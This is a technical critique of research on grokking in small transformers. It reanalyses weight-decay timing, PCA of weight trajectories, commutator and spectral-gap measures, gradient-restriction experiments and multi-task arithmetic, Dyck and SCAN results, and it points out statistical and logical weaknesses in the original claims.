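The grok steps across these experiments follow a simple pattern when measured in half-lives of weight decay. One half-life is the time a weight takes to halve when no gradient acts on it, which is about 0.69/(ηλ) steps.

| Set-up | Half-life in steps | Grok step | Grok step in half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.01, λ = 1 | 69 | about 200 | 2.9 |
| η = 0.001, λ = 1 | 690 | about 2,700 | 3.9 |
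| η = 0.00003, λ = 1 | 23,000 | about 136,000 | 5.9 |
| slow set-up, λ = 0.1 | 139,000 | about 570,000 | 4.1 |

The grok step varies by a factor of almost 3,000 when measured in steps, but only by a factor of two when measured in half-lives. In the sweep, the learning rate alone might explain this, since λ was always 1 and a lower η slows down everything. The slow set-up helps to separate the effects of η and ηλ, because its η is 20 times lower than usual while its ηλ is 200 times lower. Addition took about 200 times as long to grok in that set-up.

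The slow set-up has only two runs and changes other settings as well, so we can't conclude from it that decay determines the timing. But the results weaken Xu's argument that the slow set-up is a qualitatively different regime in which the same geometry reappears. Much of the difference between the two set-ups may be that the same process runs at a different speed. If so, a path shaped partly by the decay would look similar in both, whether or not it is related to generalisation.

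### How one-dimensional is the path?

Xu also studied the direction in which the weights travel, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points is most spread out. Each point was an attention matrix's change from its starting weights at one checkpoint, and each matrix was analyzed separately. In the grokking runs, a single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variance, and Xu describes the weights' evolution as "essentially one-dimensional".

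Paths through very many dimensions tend to look this way. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that even a long random walk has most of its variance in its first few principal components. The first alone accounts for 6/π², or about 61%. They also found that the training paths of two image-recognition models had a distribution of variance across components similar to that of a random walk with drift, so a high share is not by itself evidence of grokking.

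Xu made a similar comparison and found that the share in grokking runs was 5 to 20 standard deviations above that in random walks, so the weights move more consistently in one direction than chance would produce. The difference is only about 7 to 22 percentage points, but it amounts to many standard deviations because the share hardly varies between random walks in so many dimensions.

### Is the curvature "orthogonal" to the path?

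Xu's larger claim is that grokking networks stay within a small set of main directions while the curvature of the loss grows at right angles to them. The evidence comes from the vector δ = θ_AB − θ_BA, the difference between the end points of two gradient steps taken in opposite orders. Xu splits δ into a part along the main directions and a remainder, and defines ρ as the length of the remainder divided by the length of δ. In all 36 conditions, ρ was about 1.000.

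Almost any vector would give this result. The main directions number K = 16 to 24, and the network has P ≈ 290,000 weights. The part of a random vector that falls within K given directions has about √(K/P) of its length, which for K = 24 is 0.9%. The remainder then gives

ρ = √(1 − K/P) ≈ 0.99996.

If δ overlapped with the main directions three times as much as a random vector does, ρ would be 0.9996. That value and the value for a random vector both round to 1.000, so ρ can't show whether δ overlaps with the main directions less or more than a random vector does.

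Xu addresses this problem with a suitable control, which replaces the main directions with randomly chosen ones. The main directions captured 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of δ as the random ones. A vector that avoided the main directions would have given a ratio below 1. Xu nevertheless describes δ as predominantly orthogonal "even relative to random baselines", which is the opposite of what the control shows. The overlap is small in absolute terms, under 5%, but the curvature that D measures is more aligned with the directions in which the network travels than chance would predict.

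Some of this excess may arise because the main directions all lie within the attention matrices, which contain about 45% of the network's weights, while the random directions spread over all the weights. If δ lay entirely within the attention matrices but were otherwise random, the ratio would be about 1.5. The observed ratios are higher, so part of the overlap probably reflects real structure.

A true right angle would not support Xu's conclusion either. Xu infers from ρ ≈ 1 that curvature does not push the weights out of the main directions. But if δ, the shift in the end point caused by swapping two steps, is at right angles to those directions, then swapping the steps does move the weights out of them. Xu's conclusion would require δ to lie along the main directions, with ρ near 0.

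The current version of the study adds a test with the opposite result. Xu builds the comparison directions from the leading singular vectors of the weight matrices instead of from the path. Almost all of δ lies within these directions, except during memorisation, when the share dips to 30–50%. Both findings could be true because the two sets of directions differ, but together they don't support the view that curvature stays outside the network's own structure.

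The new results are also hard to reconcile with one another. Xu reports a share of about 1.0 in all 36 conditions but below 0.5 for the two operations that fail, even though the 36 conditions include those operations. After grokking, the share is above 0.9 in this test, but in a second test that also uses singular vectors of the weights, the overlap is below the level for random directions, which Xu puts at about 0.005.

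Xu also reports that training steps are no more aligned with δ than random vectors are. Xu concludes that the path "actively avoids" high curvature, but alignment that only matches the random level does not show avoidance. In the learning-rate sweep, alignment on the two operations tested was 0.18 to 0.86 times the random level at η = 0.0001, and 1.4 to 1.8 times at η = 0.01. The relation between path and curvature therefore depends on the learning rate, though grokking occurs at both rates.

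### Restricting the gradient

To go beyond correlation, Xu intervened in training. The first experiment begins at step 500, after the network has memorised its data. At each step it splits the gradient into g_∥, the part along 16 main directions taken from an earlier run, and g_⊥, everything else. The network then trains on

g_∥ + (1 − s)g_⊥,

where s sets the strength of the restriction. At s = 0 nothing changes, and at s = 1 only the main directions remain.

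Grokking came later as s increased. At s = 0.75 the delay was 600 to 800 steps, and at s = 1 none of the 12 runs generalised. With 16 random directions in place of the main ones, partial restriction shifted grokking by fewer than 50 steps, but full restriction again prevented it.

Xu describes this experiment in two incompatible ways, saying that motion along the main directions is necessary for grokking and also that motion outside them is necessary. The formula keeps the main directions at full strength and weakens the rest, so the experiment can test only the second claim. Testing the first would require removing g_∥ and keeping g_⊥.

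Full restriction reveals little about grokking in particular, because ordinary training fails under a similar restriction. Xu partly concedes this, noting that any 16 directions are too few. In *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, the training loss stopped falling when the researchers confined each update to the few directions in which the loss curves most. *BSFA* (2025) reports the same effect and adds that updates confined to all the other directions still lowered the loss. Both studies chose directions by the curvature of the loss, not from the training path, but they show how much learning depends on small movements outside a few prominent directions.

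Weight decay makes the full restriction even more severe. AdamW applies decay separately from the gradient, so unless Xu also switched decay off, it kept shrinking all the weights while the gradient could correct only a few combinations of them. The network may then lose the answers it had memorised. Training accuracy would show whether these runs only failed to generalise or also lost those answers.

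The evidence from partial restriction is weaker than it looks. The main directions mattered and the random ones did not, but AdamW offers a simpler explanation for part of that contrast. It divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying every gradient by the same number barely changes the updates. A random set of 16 directions holds less than 1% of the length of a typical gradient, so setting s to 0.75 with random directions amounts to dividing the whole gradient by four. AdamW cancels nearly all of that change, which may be why the control runs grokked on time.

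The main directions probably hold a larger share of the gradient. Restricting to them makes motion along them up to four times as strong relative to the rest within the attention matrices. The delay suggests that this imbalance slows grokking. Showing that the main directions are special in some further way would require a control that uses other directions with an equal share of the gradient.

### Pushing the weights along the commutator

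In the other experiment, Xu tried to trigger grokking early by pushing the weights along δ every 50 steps, starting at step 500 of addition runs. Each push was 50 to 500 times the length of a gradient step. In control runs, Xu applied pushes of the same length in random directions. All 27 runs grokked at about step 3,200, within the normal variation between seeds.

Xu concludes that a high defect is not enough to cause grokking. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that moving the weights along δ does not speed up grokking. A push moves the weights to a new point, where the loss may be no more curved than before. The pushes may also have been smaller than their step counts suggest. Once a network has fitted its data, its gradients become small, but AdamW's steps do not shrink in proportion. Even 500 gradient steps could then move the weights much less than 50 AdamW steps do.

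In a later comparison with other tasks, Xu calls modular arithmetic "rigid" because it responds weakly to such pushes. This weak response does not support the idea that the rise in the defect drives generalisation.

The two experiments alter the gradient and the position of the weights, but neither prevents the spectral gap from opening or C from falling. For single tasks, Xu's claim that the gap must open before an arithmetic network can generalise therefore rests on the order of events in the observed runs.

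## Two and three tasks learned by one network

Training one network on several tasks at once is a stricter test of the loop than separate single-task runs. The tasks share attention weights, but the network may generalise on them thousands of steps apart. If generalisation belongs to one stage of the loop, the network should generalise on every task in that stage.

Xu trained some networks on addition and multiplication modulo 97, and others on those two tasks plus x² + y², the squares task. Within each network, all tasks use the same two transformer layers (the shared trunk), and each task has its own output layer. Each output layer has about 12,500 weights, and the whole network has about 303,000 for two tasks and 315,000 for three. The network receives the pair (*a*, *b*), with no symbol for the operation, and every output layer computes its answer from the same internal vector. Training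 minimises the sum of the tasks' losses.

The other settings mostly follow the single-task experiments. For each set of tasks, Xu tried six values of λ (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1) with three seeds each. At λ = 0, no network generalised within its budget of 50,000 to 250,000 steps. With weight decay, all 30 networks grokked all their tasks, though they took longer at lower λ.

### Which task generalises first?

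According to Xu, multiplication generalises first, then squares, then addition. These are the mean grok steps for two tasks:

| λ | Addition | Multiplication | Lead of multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,133 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 16,200 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 28,267 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 45,067 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 98,833 | −866 |

Each task takes longer to learn together with others than alone. At λ = 1, each took about 13,000 steps together, compared with fewer than 3,000 alone.

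Xu reports that multiplication generalises 100 to 400 steps before addition, except in one run at λ = 0.1, where addition came first by 100 steps. The averages don't fit that description. If multiplication had led by at least 100 steps in the other two runs at λ = 0.1, it would have been ahead on average, but addition was ahead by an average of 866 steps. At λ = 0.5, multiplication's average lead was 67 steps, so in at least one run it led by fewer than 100 steps or not at all. In practice, the two tasks generalise at about the same time.

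With three tasks, the order is easier to check because Xu gives the grok step for every run:

| λ | Seed | Multiplication | Squares | Addition | Claimed order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 42 | 17,900 | 24,800 | 30,500 | yes |
| 1.0 | 137 | 15,700 | 17,500 | 19,000 | yes |
| 1.0 | 2024 | 12,300 | 13,000 | 13,900 | yes |
| 0.5 | 42 | 24,800 | 26,200 | 27,000 | yes |
| 0.5 | 137 | 25,900 | 26,800 | 26,800 | tie |
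| 0.5 | 2024 | 24,300 | 24,300 | 25,000 | tie |
| 0.3 | 42 | 62,100 | 62,400 | 62,300 | no |
| 0.3 | 137 | 51,900 | 53,600 | 53,300 | no |
| 0.3 | 2024 | 47,800 | 47,800 | 47,800 | tie |
| 0.2 | 42 | 83,500 | 86,200 | 87,400 | yes |
| 0.2 | 137 | 83,000 | 89,900 | 90,000 | yes |
| 0.2 | 2024 | 69,100 | 69,400 | 69,100 | no |
| 0.1 | 42 | 159,000 | 165,800 | 162,900 | no |
| 0.1 | 137 | 225,300 | 232,400 | 227,500 | no |
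| 0.1 | 2024 | 149,300 | 145,900 | 149,200 | no |

The claimed order holds in all three runs at λ = 1 and in none of the three at λ = 0.1. Across the whole sweep, six runs follow it strictly, six contradict it and three have ties. Multiplication tends to come first. It was first alone in 11 runs, tied for first in three and last in one. But squares came before addition in only eight runs and after it in five, close to what chance would give.

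Xu explains the order by arguing that x² + y² shares multiplicative structure with x × y, while addition is distinct. This explanation is doubtful because x² + y² is also addition, with each number replaced by its square. The order also differs from the one for tasks learned alone, where x² + y² came first.

Multiplication may be slightly easier than addition even without a shared trunk. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), transformers trained on one task averaged 35,200 steps for multiplication and 50,800 for addition. The difference is uncertain, since the study used five seeds and the multiplication runs had a standard deviation of about 17,500 steps. Networks without attention showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with 24,800 steps for multiplication and 26,800 for addition. Products with zero have an obvious answer and make up 2% of Xu's table, but this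 study left them out, so they can't explain the difference it found.

Xu also suggests that curvature predicts the order in which the network learns the tasks. In two of the three two-task runs at λ = 1, the multiplication loss had more negative curvature than the addition loss partway through training. But the network learned multiplication first in all three runs, including the one where the addition loss had more negative curvature (−22.9 against −17.4). Because the order was the same each time, these runs can't show that curvature predicts it.

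### One path for three tasks

Xu's spectral analysis covers six of the 30 grokking runs, three with two tasks and three with three. The published phase portraits come from seed 42. For the three-task run with that seed and λ = 1, the sequence in the first layer is:

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 17,600 | the matrix commutator C peaks |
| 17,900 | multiplication reaches 90% |
| 24,800 | squares reach 90% |
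| 30,500 | addition reaches 90% |

The seed 42 run separates the tasks clearly on a plot, but its staggering is far from typical. The first and last tasks are 12,600 steps apart, or 41% of the time the last one took. In the other 14 three-task runs, the spread was never more than about 17%, and in one of them all three tasks reached 90% at the same check.

Xu reports that the three tasks generalise at different positions along "a *single* trajectory", and concludes that they do not need independent transitions. The tasks share a trajectory by definition, because the trunk has only one W_Q and one W_K in each layer, so each checkpoint gives one point per layer however many tasks the network is learning.

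Xu describes the path as one large loop, although C could have risen and fallen three times, once for each task. In this run, at least, a task does not seem to need its own loop to generalise.

The timing is harder to reconcile with Xu's account. For single tasks, Xu places grokking in the alignment stage. The multi-task paper makes the stronger claim that generalisation emerges only after alignment. But multiplication reached 90% accuracy just 300 steps after C peaked. Its accuracy had to climb from about 1%, so it may well have started to generalise while C was still rising.

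C could fall substantially in 300 steps, since weight decay alone could bring it down to about 55% of its peak in that time. However, in Xu's own description of the plot, multiplication is near the peak, squares is on the way down and only addition is in the alignment region. So only addition generalised where the theory predicts generalisation. It did so 12,900 steps after the peak, long enough for weight decay to halve a weight almost 19 times if nothing else changed it.

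Xu proposes that each task has its own alignment threshold and becomes solvable when the path crosses it. This is untestable as stated, because any point where a task generalises can be called its threshold. It becomes testable if the thresholds are fixed properties of the tasks, since a path into alignment should then cross all three in the same order in every run. The tasks grok in several different orders, so either the thresholds move between runs or the low-λ runs follow a different path. Xu could check which by measuring g and C at each task's grok step in all 30 grokking runs.

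The claim that the spectral gap must open before a network generalises is slightly better supported. Xu reports that in all six runs the gap opened during the collapse of C or immediately before it. Multiplication is consistent with a weak version of the claim, in which the gap has only started to open before the network generalises. A strong version, in which one direction already dominates by then, can't be tested on the three-task run because Xu doesn't report when that dominance began.

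A single path may also hide events specific to one task. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) examined a transformer that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and squares together, reaching at least 99% accuracy on each. The paper tested whether prominent directions in the weights were also the directions that formed the network's features. The link seemed to vanish when the directions came from the optimiser's combined updates, but it was stronger than in a single-task network when they came from each task's own gradient. This measurement differs from the loop, but g and C also come from weights that all the tasks have changed, so they could miss separate transitions in the same way.

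### The first layer and the second

The path also depends on which layer Xu plots. These are the highest values of C in each layer:

| Tasks | Seed | First layer | Second layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 42 | 23.7 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| two | 137 | 20.5 | 12.2 | 1.7 |
| two | 2024 | 21.3 | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| three | 42 | 24.7 | 11.3 | 2.2 |
| three | 137 | 27.3 | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| three | 2024 | 24.6 | 12.8 | 1.9 |

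The ratio was about 1.1 for single tasks. All six ratios for two and three tasks are well above that, and every three-task ratio is higher than every two-task one. Xu concludes that the lower layer absorbs most of the extra demand when a network has more to learn.

The pattern's meaning is less clear, because C grows with the size of the matrices. If W_Q and W_K were each 26% larger in the first layer than in the second, C would be 1.6 times as high even if the matrices aligned equally well in both layers. If they were each 55% larger, C would be 2.4 times as high. The first layer may therefore simply have larger attention weights. The normalised commutator would distinguish this explanation from a difference in alignment.

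The layers also differ in timing. In the three-task run with seed 42, the second layer traced a smaller loop that peaked earlier and collapsed sooner. Multiplication, which generalised near the first layer's peak, might therefore have done so during the second layer's alignment stage. That would reduce the conflict over timing, but only by choosing the layer after seeing the result. Xu found no consistent order between the two peaks across seeds, so the claim that alignment comes before generalisation is ambiguous for these networks unless it specifies the layer.

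### Forty-two conditions, 24 runs

Xu reports that the onset of the commutator defect D, which measures whether the order of two gradient steps matters, came before grokking in all 42 conditions. Fifteen of these are two-task runs, with three seeds at each of the five positive values of λ. The other 27 come from only nine three-task runs, at λ = 1, 0.5 and 0.1, because Xu counts each of the three tasks in a run as a condition.

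Counting each task separately inflates the statistics. Xu gives a probability of 2⁻²⁷, or about one in 134 million, which assumes that the 27 successes are independent and that onset is equally likely to come before or after grokking. But the three tasks in a run share the same trunk, defect curve and onset, so an onset well before the first task groks also comes before the other two grok. Counted by run, the probability is 2⁻⁹, or one in 512. Even that overstates the evidence for a special link with grokking, as the sign test on single tasks did.

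Xu also treats the similar average leads (60,622 steps for addition, 57,144 for multiplication and 57,078 for squares) as a sign that the defect is a signal shared by all the tasks. But because the tasks share one onset, their leads can differ only as much as their grok steps do, so the similarity adds no information about the defect. The leads do give another check on the order of generalisation, since squares came on average 66 steps before multiplication in these nine runs, which Xu trained afresh for the purpose.

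How much warning the onset gives varies widely:

| λ | Two tasks: mean lead | Share of grok step | Three tasks: mean lead | Share of grok step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6,533 | 53% | 8,900 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 800 | 5% | 18,800 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 9,067 | 32% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 27,400 | 61% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 68,467 | 70% | 147,144 | 97% |

Xu describes the three-task share as rising steadily as λ falls, but it dips from 82% to 77% before reaching 97%. For two tasks, the dip at λ = 0.5 is much deeper. Xu suggests that this much decay allows an unusually direct route to generalisation with two tasks, and that a third task removes the slack this route depends on, but no experiment tests this explanation.

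The longest lead times are the least convincing. At λ = 0.3 and below, the defect in the two-task runs was erratic, jumping to between 100 and 5,000 times its baseline and then falling all the way back. Its running median stayed flat until shortly before grokking. Dating the onset to the first high reading may therefore pick out an early spike. In the three-task run with seed 42 and λ = 0.1, Xu dates the onset to step 3,700 and the grokking of addition to step 162,900. A signal that appears in the first 3% of the run and may then subside is a weak forecast. Requiring the defect to stay high would probably shorten the lead times at low λ considerably.

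### What the tasks share inside the network

Even if the loop has no separate stage for each task, the tasks might share mechanisms in the trunk. Xu offers several kinds of evidence, some for sharing and some against.

Xu compared the weights of each pair of output layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With three tasks, all the similarities lay between −0.01 and 0.008, and Xu infers that the trunk keeps the tasks geometrically separate. However, an output layer has 128 × 97 = 12,416 weights apart from any offsets. Two random vectors of that length typically have a similarity of about ±0.009, so the output layers are as different as unrelated layers would be. They could still read similar features of the trunk, because the features that indicate "14" as a sum need not indicate "14" as a product.

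Another experiment rebuilds the trained network from its starting weights plus a few main directions of the path they took during training. At λ = 1, three-task networks needed three to five directions to reach at least 90% accuracy on every task, while two-task networks needed six or seven. Xu argues that a third task forces the solutions to pack more tightly, which is plausible. On average, three-task networks needed fewer directions at four of the five positive values of λ and slightly more at λ = 0.3.

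Xu goes on to claim that accuracy stays near chance until the critical number of directions and then jumps, and that the leading direction reflects memorisation alone. The detailed results contradict this. For three tasks with seed 42 and λ = 1, accuracy on unseen pairs was:

| Directions | Addition | Multiplication | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 36.7% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
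| 3 | 74.4% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 72.5% | 76.2% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 96.5% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

A network rebuilt from the leading direction alone gets almost half of the squares right, compared with about 1% by chance, so that direction must carry some of what the network has learned about the task. The improvement is uneven, but it doesn't come all at once.

More tasks also make the path less straight. The leading direction accounted for 68–83% of the variance in single-task runs, 55–59% in the query and key matrices of the two-task network with seed 42, and 49–65% across all the attention matrices of the three-task networks at λ = 1. A long random walk gives about 61%, so by this measure the matrices that define the loop no longer move in a noticeably more consistent direction than they would by chance.

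The most direct evidence of sharing comes from a later paper. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, took the main directions of recent weight updates, nudged the network along each one and recorded which pairs (*a*, *b*) the nudge affected most. In a network trained on addition alone, the effect varied with *a* + *b* like a wave of frequency 25 or 26, meaning that it completed about that many cycles as the sum ran from 0 to 96. In a network trained on squares alone, frequency 26 held only 9% of the wave pattern's power. In the three-task network it held 20% and became the strongest frequency. (If the power were spread evenly, each frequency would have about 2%.)

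Xu interprets this as the squares task reusing the mechanism for addition. In the multi-task paper's account of this run, however, squares generalised 5,700 steps before addition, so it can't simply have reused a finished mechanism. The two tasks may have developed a shared one together. One matching frequency in one run is also weak evidence, because networks trained on the same task can settle on different frequencies. Training squares alongside multiplication only would test the reuse explanation, which would fail if frequency 26 became just as strong without addition. Xu proposes such an experiment as future work. The paper studies weight updates and doesn't plot the loop for the three-task network.

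### Deleting part of the gradient

Xu also repeated the gradient restriction from the single-task study, deleting various fractions of the remainder (the part of the gradient outside the path's main directions). The experiment used one seed (42) and one value of λ (1). The table gives the mean grok step across tasks:

| Fraction deleted | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14,050 | 22,400 |
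| 1% | 18,100 | 28,400 |
| 2% | 21,050 | 36,200 |
| 3% | 23,400 | 32,500 |
| 5% | 36,900 | 32,000 |
| 7% | 42,500 | 50,100 |
| 10%, 15% and 25% | not by step 50,000 | not by step 60,000 |
| 50% | 36,850 | – |

Xu interprets 10% as a sharp threshold beyond which the networks can no longer generalise by their original route. Xu argues that the two-task network recovers at 50% because it has spare capacity and can find another route, while the three-task network has no spare capacity.

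The time limit may partly explain the cliff. Between 5% and 7% deletion, the step at which two-task networks grokked rose by about 2,800 for each additional percentage point. At the same rate, a network with 10% deleted would grok at about step 51,000, just after the run ended. Longer runs would show whether these networks had lost the ability to generalise or needed more time.

The results don't yet show that learning two tasks differs from learning three. The two-task network failed at 10%, 15% and 25% and recovered only at 50%, but the three-task results stop at 25%. The two networks behave alike wherever both have results, so the three-task network might also recover at 50%.

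The experiment used only one seed, so chance could also have affected the results. The undisturbed three-task network learned addition by step 25,600 in this experiment, but took until step 30,500 in the main experiment with the same seed and λ. Small irregularities in the table, such as the longer delay at 2% than at 5%, may mean nothing. The recovery at 50% is a larger effect, but it comes from a single run.

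In a related experiment in the same paper, Xu weakened the remainder by 25% in two-task networks with three seeds. The networks still grokked, but 70–140% later than usual. With seed 42, grokking moved from about step 13,900 to step 23,700. Yet in the table, deleting 25% with that seed prevented grokking for 50,000 steps. These results conflict unless the two experiments used different main directions. Single-task networks grokked even after losing 75% of the remainder.

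Xu reports grok steps for the altered runs, but not g or C, so even a clear result here would not test the loop. The evidence linking the loop to generalisation would be much stronger if the delayed networks still traced the loop, with the same delay as grokking.

### Other networks that learned several tasks

Other researchers have trained transformers on several modular tasks at once. None of the studies below measured the loop, but they offer evidence on the narrower question of whether tasks that share a network usually generalise together or in a set order.

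Furuta and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on a mixture of addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 97. Each example included a symbol for the operation, so the network had to give only one answer. The networks eventually grokked all three tasks together, but only with more data. Training on 30% of each table was enough for one operation but not for all three. Multiplication improved the most slowly, the reverse of Xu's order. The two set-ups differ in network depth, in the share of data used for training and in how they indicate which answer to give, so it is hard to say which difference matters. But networks that learn arithmetic clearly do not always learn multiplication first.

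In an informal experiment, a one-layer transformer learned addition and multiplication modulo 113, with the share of addition problems varied from 30% to 70%. The operation with more examples grokked sooner. The experiment also tracked the local learning coefficient, an estimate of the network's complexity at a given point in training. The coefficient rose as the network memorised its examples and fell once as it generalised. As with Xu's loop, a measure of the whole network showed a single transition even though the tasks generalised at different times. However, sudden spikes in the loss made the curves noisy, so two small declines could have looked like one.

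Training on several tasks together sometimes helps a network generalise. The polynomial a² + ab + b² never grokked in Xu's single-task runs, and when Furuta and colleagues trained a network on it alone, the network needed 80% of the table to generalise. When they trained it together with a² + b² and (a + b)², it generalised with 30%. For a³ + ab, which needed 90% alone, adding (a + b)³ raised test accuracy, but accuracy levelled off before full generalisation.

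This suggests a better control for the loop than setting λ to zero. One network could learn a² + ab + b² alone and another could learn it alongside tasks that help, with the same weight decay and the same share of the table. If only the second network traced the loop, weight decay alone could not explain it. The second network would also grok the added tasks, so the experiment would need another mixture whose added tasks don't help with a² + ab + b².

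Learning tasks jointly becomes difficult when there are hundreds of them. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on functions of the form *ax* + *by* modulo 29, where each choice of *a* and *b* is a different task. The network isn't given *a* and *b* and has to infer the rule from up to 32 worked examples. When the researchers chose tasks at random and did not balance the batches, the loss typically stuck at around 3.0, not far below the 3.37 that guessing gives. Training worked once they chose tasks in related groups of four, gave every task equal space in each batch and used the same inputs for all tasks.

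In one such run with 256 tasks, the network learned six almost immediately and the rest later. He and colleagues measured this on the training curve, so it shows staggered learning but not necessarily staggered grokking. The pattern of a few early tasks followed by a large group still differs from Xu's small hierarchy.

The number of tasks also determined what kind of generalisation appeared. With few tasks, the larger networks could handle new inputs only for rules they had trained on, but from about 256 tasks they could infer rules they had never seen. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) used the same kind of task and estimated how much a network's predictions vary across the weight settings that are plausible given its training data. This variation was high for networks trained on 32 tasks and dropped sharply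 at 256 and 512, where generalisation to new rules appeared. Like the loop, the variation can be computed without the right answers, and it requires no particular pair of matrices. Because Qchohi and Rossi pooled accuracy over tasks, their results cannot show whether networks generalised on some tasks before others.

Generalisation can also fade. He and colleagues found that in six-layer networks trained on 256 tasks, the ability to infer new rules rose and then declined as training continued, probably because the networks eventually came to rely on memorisation. Xu's loop doesn't include such a decline. If alignment produces generalisation, the spectral gap should close again or C should rise as the ability disappears. If neither changes, a network can be aligned in Xu's sense without generalising.

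## The loop outside arithmetic: bracket depth and command translation

All the paths so far come from arithmetic modulo 97, mostly from operations that amount to addition with the symbols relabelled. In the early-warning preprint, Xu plots the same two quantities for networks that count brackets and networks that translate commands. These networks also generalise late, but their paths have a different shape, and the spectral gap is still small when they first reach high test accuracy.

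### The two tasks

Dyck-1 is the formal language of balanced strings made from one kind of bracket. After each bracket, the network must output the current nesting depth, so the correct outputs for (()()) are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. Each string has 24 brackets, so the depth ranges from 0 to 12. The network trains on only 50 strings and is tested on 5,000 others. The network is a two-layer causal transformer, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

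SCAN pairs simple English commands with sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Xu trained an encoder-decoder transformer on 2,048 pairs chosen at random from about 14,000 and tested it on pairs left out of training. Three layers process the command, and three more produce the actions one at a time.

Both networks are small. Xu reports about 150,000 and 1.5 million weights, but the stated dimensions imply about 260,000 and 3.9 million.

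For the loop, Xu compared three seeds with λ = 1, all of which grokked, and three with λ = 0, none of which did. The portraits show the first layer of the Dyck network and the first decoder layer of the SCAN network, where Xu analysed the matrices that let each action draw on earlier actions. The command reaches the decoder through a separate set of attention matrices.

### A path with no climb

The matrix commutator C rises and then falls in Xu's loop, but in the Dyck and SCAN networks it is highest at the start, when the weights are still random. It falls from about 8 to below 0.1 in Dyck, and declines from about 11 in SCAN. The spectral gap grows from about 0.03 to as much as 1.89 in Dyck and to between 0.19 and 0.62 in SCAN. The path therefore starts at the top left of the plane, moves down the left side, then bends and ends at the bottom right. It has no stage in which C rises from a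 low value while the gap is small.

Xu still reports a "commutator peak", at about step 600 in Dyck and step 1,500 in SCAN, but describes it as a local maximum or an inflection, where the decline stalls before speeding up. In Dyck, each attention head's C falls from about 1.0 to 0.32–0.35 by step 600. Weight decay alone would bring it to 0.30 over the same 600 steps, so shrinking weights could account for most of the drop up to the supposed peak.

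All four heads changed together, which Xu takes as a sign that the whole layer reorganises. Uniform shrinkage would also affect every head equally.

The control runs stayed near their starting points. C remained at about 8 to 8.4 in Dyck and 11.2 to 11.5 in SCAN, and the gap never exceeded 0.14 in Dyck or 0.033 in SCAN. Xu regards this contrast as the clearest sign of the mechanism, but the controls had no weight decay to shrink their weights. Two runs from the same study's learning-rate sweep, a SCAN run at η = 0.001 and a Dyck run at η = 0.003, would make better controls because they had weight decay (λ = 1) but never grokked. If their paths also went down and to the right, the shape would not be specific to generalisation.

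### Six runs, seed by seed

The next table shows when events occurred in the six grokking runs. The last two columns give ratios from *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), for the same tasks and seeds, that measure how far one direction dominated W_Q. The grok step here is the first step at which test accuracy reaches 95%.

| Task | Seed | Onset of defect D | "Peak" of C | Grok step | σ₁/σ₂ at grok step | σ₁/σ₂ at end |
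|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 42 | 200 | 600 | 600 | 1.13 | 3,187 |
| Dyck | 137 | 200 | 600 | 1,400 | 1.19 | 2,841 |
| Dyck | 2024 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | 1.09 | 1,756 |
| SCAN | 42 | 700 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1.05 | 12.4 |
| SCAN | 137 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 1.11 | 8.7 |
| SCAN | 2024 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 1.02 | 6.3 |

When these networks reached 95%, σ₁ was only 2–19% larger than σ₂, and one direction came to dominate only later. The controls, which never generalised, ended with σ₁/σ₂ ratios below 1.2 in Dyck and below 1.1 in SCAN, so σ₁ and σ₂ were about as close in the grokking networks at 95% as in the controls.

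Xu accepts this, calling the dominant direction a consequence of grokking and attributing it to weight decay acting on a network that already generalises. Xu's claim in the multi-task paper that alignment must come first may hold for some arithmetic runs, but on this evidence it isn't a general rule.

The timing of the fall in C is less clear. Xu places it after grokking when summarising the order of events, but later in the paper describes a causal chain in which the fall comes before generalisation and helps to produce it.

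The "peak" of C is also a poor guide to when a network will generalise. It came at the same step in all three seeds of each task, although the seeds grokked up to 800 steps apart in Dyck and 1,500 in SCAN. Widely spaced checkpoints could hide small shifts, but a signal closely tied to generalisation should have come later in the slower runs.

Xu reports that the commutator defect D, which depends on the order of gradient steps, rises before C peaks in all six runs, but in SCAN seed 137 it rose 200 steps after the peak. In Dyck seed 42, C peaked at the grok step, which Xu counts as a success because the peak was no later than grokking.

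### The order depends on the threshold

Elsewhere in the same paper, Xu uses a stricter definition of grokking, which requires at least 98% test accuracy at three checks in a row. This changes the dates considerably:

| Task | Seed | First reaches 95% | Stays at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 42 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck | 137 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Dyck | 2024 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| SCAN | 42 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
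| SCAN | 137 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| SCAN | 2024 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

In SCAN, seed 2024 is the fastest to grok under one definition and the slowest under the other. Under the stricter definition, the gap between σ₁ and σ₂ might also open before grokking. In Dyck seed 2024, the grokking dates under the two definitions are 6,500 steps apart, more than nine half-lives of weight decay. Values of σ₁/σ₂ at the later dates would show whether the order of grokking and the gap's opening reverses.

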